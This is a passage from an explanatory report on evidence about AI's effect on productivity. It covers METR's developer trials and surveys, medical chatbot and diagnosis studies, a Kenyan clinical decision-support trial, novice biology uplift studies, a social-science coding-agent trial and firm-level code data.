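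They did test how much the models relied on the score, by withholding the scoring method and the data used to check progress in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both lost slightly more than half. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had the scores available when they did the tasks. If Opus 5.5 also lost half of its efficiency without quick feedback, it would lose its lead over those experts but still be about level with them.

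Without a score, both models nearly always built their own tests of progress, which is a small version of METR's evaluation-design task. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that might resemble the hidden test. This was more sensible, but it still depended on guessing correctly what somebody else wanted to measure.

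Even with a score available, the models had weaknesses that could matter more in open-ended research. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so a high score within 40 hours may not have required originality.

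People can also supply the judgment that models lack. A researcher who chooses a good problem and builds a reliable test for it can leave much of the experimenting to a model. Two weeks before METR published its results on judgment, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the possibility that AI could be about doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If so, this division of work may be part of the reason.

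## Randomized trials with software developers

A benchmark score describes a model working alone, but most developers who used AI tools in 2025 still did much of each job themselves. A randomized trial can measure whether the tools save them time. METR ran the best-known such trial from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, although the developers thought the tools had sped them up.

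### METR's first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues to work on, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 issues. On those, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

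Developers reported their total working time on each issue, including any changes a reviewer asked for, so sloppy work would not have saved much time. Listing the issues before the coin flip also mattered. Trials that count lines of code or pull requests can show a gain when developers merely write longer code or split the same work into more pieces.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
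|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

METR estimated that issues in the AI group took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be trivial or about twice the estimate. On raw averages, they took 34% longer, but the developers' forecasts suggested that random assignment had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, and METR's estimate adjusts for this.

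At the average slowdown, an issue that needs an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would think the same issue needed 89 minutes without it. Developers do each issue only once, so they never see how long the other way would have taken. Although they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, they were reasonably good at telling long issues from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

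### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes, using interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of issues. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other nine. The trial was too small for any one of these comparisons to be conclusive.

Four of the five likely causes of the slowdown concern how well the AI suited the developers and their projects. The developers knew their code very well, and they slowed down more on kinds of work they had done before. The projects were large and complex, and the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for compatibility with older software. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and 56% of them said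 they often had to make major changes to AI code. METR later found that code can pass its tests and still need work before a maintainer would merge it, which is consistent with these explanations.

The fifth likely cause is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to stop using it, but they didn't realize it was slowing them down. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand. AI did help with unfamiliar things. Another developer, using a Git feature for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

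One participant, the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project with about a million lines of code, later reported that the agent ignored the conventions of neighboring files when it had to write large numbers of tests. After the participant had refined the prompt several times, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row, then make a bizarre mistake and have to be restarted. One of these jobs took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the expected hour. Some tasks without AI also overran, so a single example proves little. But the participant found guiding the agent through repetitive work more fun than doing it by hand, which may help explain why the developers thought they were going faster.

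Inexperience with the tools is not a very convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest. METR also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, although people might still improve over hundreds of hours. Developers mostly used models that were current at the time, and other ways of analyzing the data gave similar results.

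Developers may have done more on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take, though that difference could be due to chance. More code also isn't necessarily more useful, and the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

The trial supports the skeptics on one important point, because access to models with impressive benchmark scores slowed these developers down. But some of the slowdown came from how people used the tools. If the developers had known when AI would help, they could have used it only then and lost almost no time. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

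### Trials with other results

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saved developers time, but on easier tasks or with looser measures. Becker and colleagues cite a trial by Peng and colleagues in which developers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster. The developers could see in advance the tests it had to pass, and models' training data probably contains many similar programs.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a more realistic trial, in which Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google developers a C++ task to measure the effect of three AI features, including code completion and a chat assistant. According to Becker and colleagues, the developers with AI were 21% faster. All 96 had the same task, whereas METR's participants worked on their own projects, where their expertise counted for more.

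In the largest set of trials, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave randomly selected developers a tool that suggests code completions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the results for 4,867 developers and finds that those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks stayed the same size, that means about 21% less time per task. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI helps people least with work they already know well.

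Developers' opinions also differed from measured results in a three-week Microsoft trial from 2024. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, an unsigned review, 106 engineers completed the trial and came to rate AI tools as clearly more useful and enjoyable, but the company's records showed no significant difference in code changes, pull requests or development time. A trial this short could easily miss a modest gain, so it is better evidence about opinions than about productivity.

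Two small comparisons from 2026 had opposite results. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave developers 25 minutes for programming tasks that involved databases and outside services. The 62 people with AI had a higher completion rate on every part than the 14 without it. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers tried six tasks. Two people used an agent on each task, and two worked without AI. On the first day of the study, those with the agent finished 3 of 12 attempts in time, and those without it finished 9 of 12. Unlike METR's participants, the robotics developers rated the work slightly harder with the agent. With so few people, the result could be due to who happened to get which task, but it suggests that specialized work could still go badly with an agent in 2026.

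### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results were unreliable.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects other posts that reported the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

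The new developers' estimated gain from AI was smaller than the returning group's, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If mature code had been the main reason for the first slowdown, the new developers should have gained more, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

According to METR (2026), the bigger problem was that AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

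An invented example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is

(70 × 5% + 30 × 60%)/100 = 21.5%

Now suppose the developers withhold half of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial covers the remaining 85 tasks and finds a saving of

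(70 × 5% + 15 × 60%)/85 = 14.7%

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submit, but it can't correct for bias from the tasks they withhold. Recruiting more developers wouldn't remove that bias if they withheld the same kinds of tasks.

A better model could make the measured saving smaller. Suppose a new model saves 80% on those 30 tasks, and developers now refuse to do any of them without AI. The true average saving rises to 27.5%, but the trial measures only 5% because it no longer includes those tasks.

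Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks in the group without AI, that group's average time falls and AI looks less helpful than it is. Agents also made working time hard to record, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If two tasks run side by side for two hours and the developer records two hours for each, the recorded total is four hours when only two have passed.

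METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also says that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by an outside analyst who writes as TFD (2026), tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. The time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. Assuming that half of the relevant data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favorable results in the trial, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%. These assumptions were deliberately favorable to AI, but the true saving could still be higher, because the tasks that developers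 withheld may have had larger savings than any in the data. Developers' expectations partly predicted where AI would help, even though their average estimates in the first trial had been far too high.

### What technical workers report

Surveys can reach the AI enthusiasts who avoid trials, because respondents don't have to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

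These figures are far above anything in METR's trials. Even the 18% saving among returning developers amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast. Better models may explain some of the difference, since the second trial began in August 2025. The survey also covered many people who weren't software developers, and it probably attracted people with strong views on AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

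The respondents' recollections are another reason for caution. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way that month, and developers in it believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. They had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey covered different people and concerned value rather than speed, so its estimate for 2025 could still be right. But the first trial shows that people can sincerely report gains of this size when AI is slowing them down.

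METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of productivity, because the employer gets most of the benefit. The answers do suggest that people like working with AI, but the first trial showed that they can like it even when it slows them down.

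### Why speed and value differ

Even an accurate report of a threefold speedup wouldn't mean that someone's work was worth three times as much, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. Without AI, the researcher would never have built the dashboard, and the project may hardly need it. METR staff call such jobs "Cadillac tasks".

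METR (2026) distinguishes three measures: the speedup on tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on tasks they choose once they have it, and the increase in the value of their work, which normally lies between the two speedups.

METR illustrates the difference with an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the new day produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speedup on the new tasks is 1.5.

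METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value if the number of documents stays the same. With four documents, doubling the pull requests from four to eight raises value from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, which is about 1.41 times as much.

The more AI speeds up one kind of work, the more the three measures differ. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

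| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Increase in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speedup on the new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

In the second example, the engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast while producing only 2.24 times as much value. The survey's medians were similar, with a threefold gain in speed and at most a twofold gain in value. So the two answers are consistent, though both could be too high.

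The ordering depends on people knowing where AI helps and choosing their tasks well, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Someone who overestimates AI may spend too much time on tasks where it seems impressive, and so gain less value than the speedup on the old tasks would suggest.

METR's trials probably measure something between the speedup on tasks developers would choose without AI and the speedup on tasks they would choose with it, because developers chose their tasks knowing that AI might or might not be available. By late 2025, some participants said that agents had changed what they worked on outside the trial. Even an unbiased result would therefore not include any benefit from taking on new kinds of work.

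The same problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory, who calculated that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But each "task" in their data is a broad category, such as preparing reports and memos. Workers may use Claude only for the memos it can write quickly, so applying the 80% saving to the whole category would exaggerate the gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found that faster individual work may not increase a company's output if code review can't keep up.

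### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by choosing the tasks themselves. Bennett et al. (2026) registered an experiment of this kind, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. It scores developers' work against a list of requirements and tests whether AI helps less when the instructions are an interview transcript, which is closer to how a client might explain a job. The AI models also attempt every task alone, which could show whether people are using capable tools badly.

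METR also ran a trial in which no one had to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November 30, all participants tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

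Better models can therefore make people faster, at least on this task. The Remote Labor Index had ranked the two models in the same order. But participants had a clear score to improve, the program's running time, and models are especially good at that kind of work. METR counted only active human time, so a model that could work longer without help would have an advantage even if the whole job took just as long. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much faster it made them.

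## Randomized trials in medicine, biology and social science

METR's trials compared developers who had AI with developers who didn't. Some studies in medicine and biology also tested the model alone on the same tasks. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 60% of diagnoses right, a model gets 90%, and the doctor gets 65% with the model's help. The model's help adds only five points, and the doctor would have done 25 points better by copying its answers. A benchmark score corresponds to the 90%, so even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how much the tool helps.

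Studies of earlier models found the same pattern. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model. In both, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

### A chatbot for the public

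Bean and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford, tested whether the same thing happens when members of the public ask a chatbot for medical advice. Each of 1,298 adults in the UK read one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a student on a night out suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

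The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now very old.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and questions directly, with no user involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right action alone |
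|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to roughly 45% of cases. With every model, participants chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, compared with 20% for guessing.

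The table shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation with users. This drop of about 26 points occurred because the user left something out or the model misread what the user wrote. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models did in conversation. The models typically suggested two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

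Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

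The users are only partly to blame for this. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask. A chatbot that relies on a complete description lacks a skill the job requires, and a test that supplies that description can't reveal the problem. The trial therefore supports the skeptics' complaint about exam-style benchmarks, but it provides no evidence that leaked answers produced the high scores.

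Ordinary benchmarks did not predict the results. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients played by a language model were also a poor substitute for the participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

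The participants were paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to describe them carefully, but they may also be frightened. The trial is therefore better evidence that something goes wrong between chatbot and user than of how often it happens to real patients.

### AI against doctors on simulated cases

According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests before it makes a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study of the system published in *Science* on October 22. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and generalist physicians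 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Microsoft's first report on the system, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), made a comparison that was less fair to the doctors. The 21 physicians in that test got 20% of the cases right, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that they could not use textbooks or ask colleagues. The physicians in the Science study had reference materials and still got only 36% right, so that restriction explains only part of the gap. But a generalist would normally refer such a difficult case to a specialist, who might have done much better. The emergency cases are a more reasonable test of generalists, and MAI-DxO scored 33 points higher than the physicians there too.

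These results are strong evidence that AI can reason through a diagnosis better than many doctors can. But the simulation removes several parts of a doctor's work. Asking about a symptom brings a clear written answer, whereas a real patient may forget it, play it down or describe it misleadingly. Nobody has to examine the patient and decide whether a faint sound in the chest is abnormal. The hardest cases are ones a medical journal chose to publish, while most people who visit a clinic have something common. A system good at spotting rare diseases could order too many tests for them. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

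Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to real practice in an April 2026 study, also in Science. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of actual patients whom the emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, had led to heart inflammation. However, the model still relied on information that hospital staff had collected and written down.

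### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records system. The tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and gives advice automatically. Because a trained person describes the symptoms, this setup avoids one of the problems in the Oxford trial.

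*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Three of the study's Penda researchers also joined academics from Kenya and the UK in a randomized trial of a nearly identical tool. The University of Birmingham calls this trial one of the first to measure whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

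*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports on this trial, which tested a decision support tool using GPT-4o from April to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 of the 103 officers' patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

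Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, though, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of those in the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

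Other results were clearly positive. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes when the officer had used the tool. The odds of approval were about 1.7 times as high for all three. Because the experts judged written records, some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The tool didn't noticeably change how often officers gave antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. It lowered spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost four cents.

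Officers often received good advice but didn't fully act on it. The tool shows a red alert when it classifies something in the notes as wrong or potentially harmful. A panel reviewed 1,000 visits with such alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. As in Oxford, much of the model's knowledge never reached the patient, even though the users were trained clinicians. Following all the advice would also have been risky, because the panel rated 4% of it as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

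A trial like this can also miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the tool and said the child would otherwise have gone home. An undetected heart defect might easily not lead to treatment failure within 14 days. Deaths and hospital stays would be more meaningful outcomes, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change. Penda already gave its staff regular audits and feedback, so the tool might make a bigger difference in clinics with lower standards.

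### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested people with no experience on computer-based problems and on physical laboratory work, using models from about the same time.

In the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5.) Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

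The models often did even better alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because the participants could not know in advance which model would do best. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, participants with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Only ten people worked on the question-and-answer benchmarks, so their individual habits could have affected these figures.

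In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested LLM assistance in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants were not taught the techniques and had to work out what to do and choose their own materials.

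The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

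The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. The actual rates were so low that, they later calculated, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. Both predictions were far too high, but the result doesn't rule out the ratio between them.

The secondary outcomes suggest that the models helped a little:

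- People with models succeeded more often on four of five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, which just missed statistical significance.
- They also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with fewer attempts.
- More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that combined all the tasks, which the researchers added afterward, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

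The models' mistakes were one of several reasons so few participants succeeded in the end. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when participants had to plan the DNA assembly, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

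Other problems had more to do with how people used the models, or with the limits of written help. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although the work includes judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because watching someone handle a pipette teaches more than reading about it.

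Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. The developers in METR's study, by contrast, still overestimated AI after months of using it. People may correct such beliefs faster in a laboratory, where failures such as dead cells are hard to overlook.

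### Social scientists with a coding agent

Much of quantitative social science is programming, such as cleaning data and running statistical tests, so coding agents ought to suit it well. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, published on December 7, 2026, describes a randomized trial of the company's agent, Claude Code. The researchers include Thomas Lyttelton and Nathan Wilmers, who recruited participants for a team at MIT's business school. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study, which is a reason for caution about the favorable findings but hardly about the unfavorable one.

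In March 2026, a team recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. Over the six months after the trial began, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

Six months is too short to expect many extra papers. A study in these fields commonly takes a year or more to go from idea to finished draft, so most papers submitted by September would have been under way before anyone got Claude Code. If the extra projects are worthwhile, they should begin to appear as papers in 2027. If the number of papers hasn't risen by then, probably either researchers abandoned the extra projects or something other than programming, such as writing or getting data, limits how much they can finish.

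The 14% increase in projects may include ideas that people would once have dropped before touching any data, but now count because a coding agent makes it easy to begin. The change in how people worked was also fairly small. Those offered Claude Code were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether results hold up under different assumptions (39% against 28%). If the entire increase in projects came from an extra 11% of people taking up AI, each of them would have had to more than double the number they started. More plausibly, many others switched from an ordinary chatbot to a more capable agent, which these percentages wouldn't show, or chance made the estimate too high.

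Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than researchers who hadn't, and an automated grader rated the quality of their work higher. But as with other comparisons of users and non-users, this may be because productive researchers adopted the tools sooner.

Recruiting people who didn't already use agents avoided the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, in which developers refused to work without AI, but it also means the result applies to late adopters. Researchers who expected agents to help them most had probably started using them already, and may have gained more. Regular use among the social scientists surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October, so the group of late adopters is shrinking.

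### Better models or better use

None of these trials used the models of late 2026, and the two medical trials used GPT-4o or models of similar age. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own medical benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, released in 2025. It attributes slow progress in real clinics to the "model-implementation gap", its term for the difference between what models can do and how people use them.

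Better models could narrow this gap in the Oxford trial even if users behaved the same way. Users chose almost at random from the conditions the chatbot suggested, so their answers depended largely on the quality of its suggestions. If 80% of the suggestions had been relevant instead of 34%, many more users would have reached a right answer. A model that asked good questions, as MAI-DxO does, could also recover some of the information users left out. In the laboratory, more accurate DNA sequences would have removed one of the main obstacles.

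There is less evidence that practice or training would help. Everyone in the laboratory trial received four hours of training in using language models, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least. Changing how an organization introduces the tool looks more promising. Korom and colleagues found that the benefits in Kenya depended on fitting AI Consult into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it.

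Users could also defer to the model more often. This would have raised their scores in the Oxford study and on most of the computer-based biology problems, but users have to know when to defer. The novices who improved on the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam would have scored lower if they had copied them, and a clinical officer who accepted every red alert would sometimes have harmed a patient.

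Repeating the Oxford trial with current models and new scenarios of the same kind would be a cheap way to measure how much of the problem remains. If users now did nearly as well as the model alone, the failures of 2024 were mostly due to the models used then. If the model alone scored close to 100% but its users still did no better than people with a search engine, further gains on medical benchmarks would do little for the public until somebody redesigned how users and models exchange information.

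## Records from firms and code platforms

The trials followed individuals for a few hours to a few months. Even if AI reliably speeds up one person, the employer may not finish more work, because other people have to review, test and release what that person writes. Economists call the share of an early gain that reaches final output its pass-through. Researchers can use records from companies, and from platforms such as GitHub, to follow software from the first line of code to the finished product. But nobody assigned the AI tools at random, so researchers have to find a fair comparison some other way.

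### 718 firms wrote more code without clearly finishing more work

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records connect the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to changes in code, reviews, meetings and Jira, a task-tracking program.

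Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or never. Suppose one firm gets coding agents in January 2025 and another in January 2026. During 2025, pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference, 23 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of lasting differences between the firms and of any trend that affects them all equally.

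The method assumes that without the agents, early adopters would have followed the same path as the others. Chen and Stratton defend this by noting that companies gather information, get approval from security and legal staff, and run a small pilot before they buy software. They argue that the time this takes varies for reasons that probably have little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm that rushed the approval because it was about to build a big new product would have written more code even without the agents.

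| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed issues and larger projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Unlike agents, assistants only suggest code or answer questions in a chat. An issue counts as complete only once its code is in the live product. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed issues, so the true effect could be zero or a useful gain such as 8%. At most about 40% of the increase in code carried over into completed issues.

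The number of issues would understate the gain if teams had started putting more work into each one. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. Teams may still have spent the saved time on work that doesn't complete more issues, such as the extra testing, more careful reviews and tidying up of old code that Jellyfish suggests.

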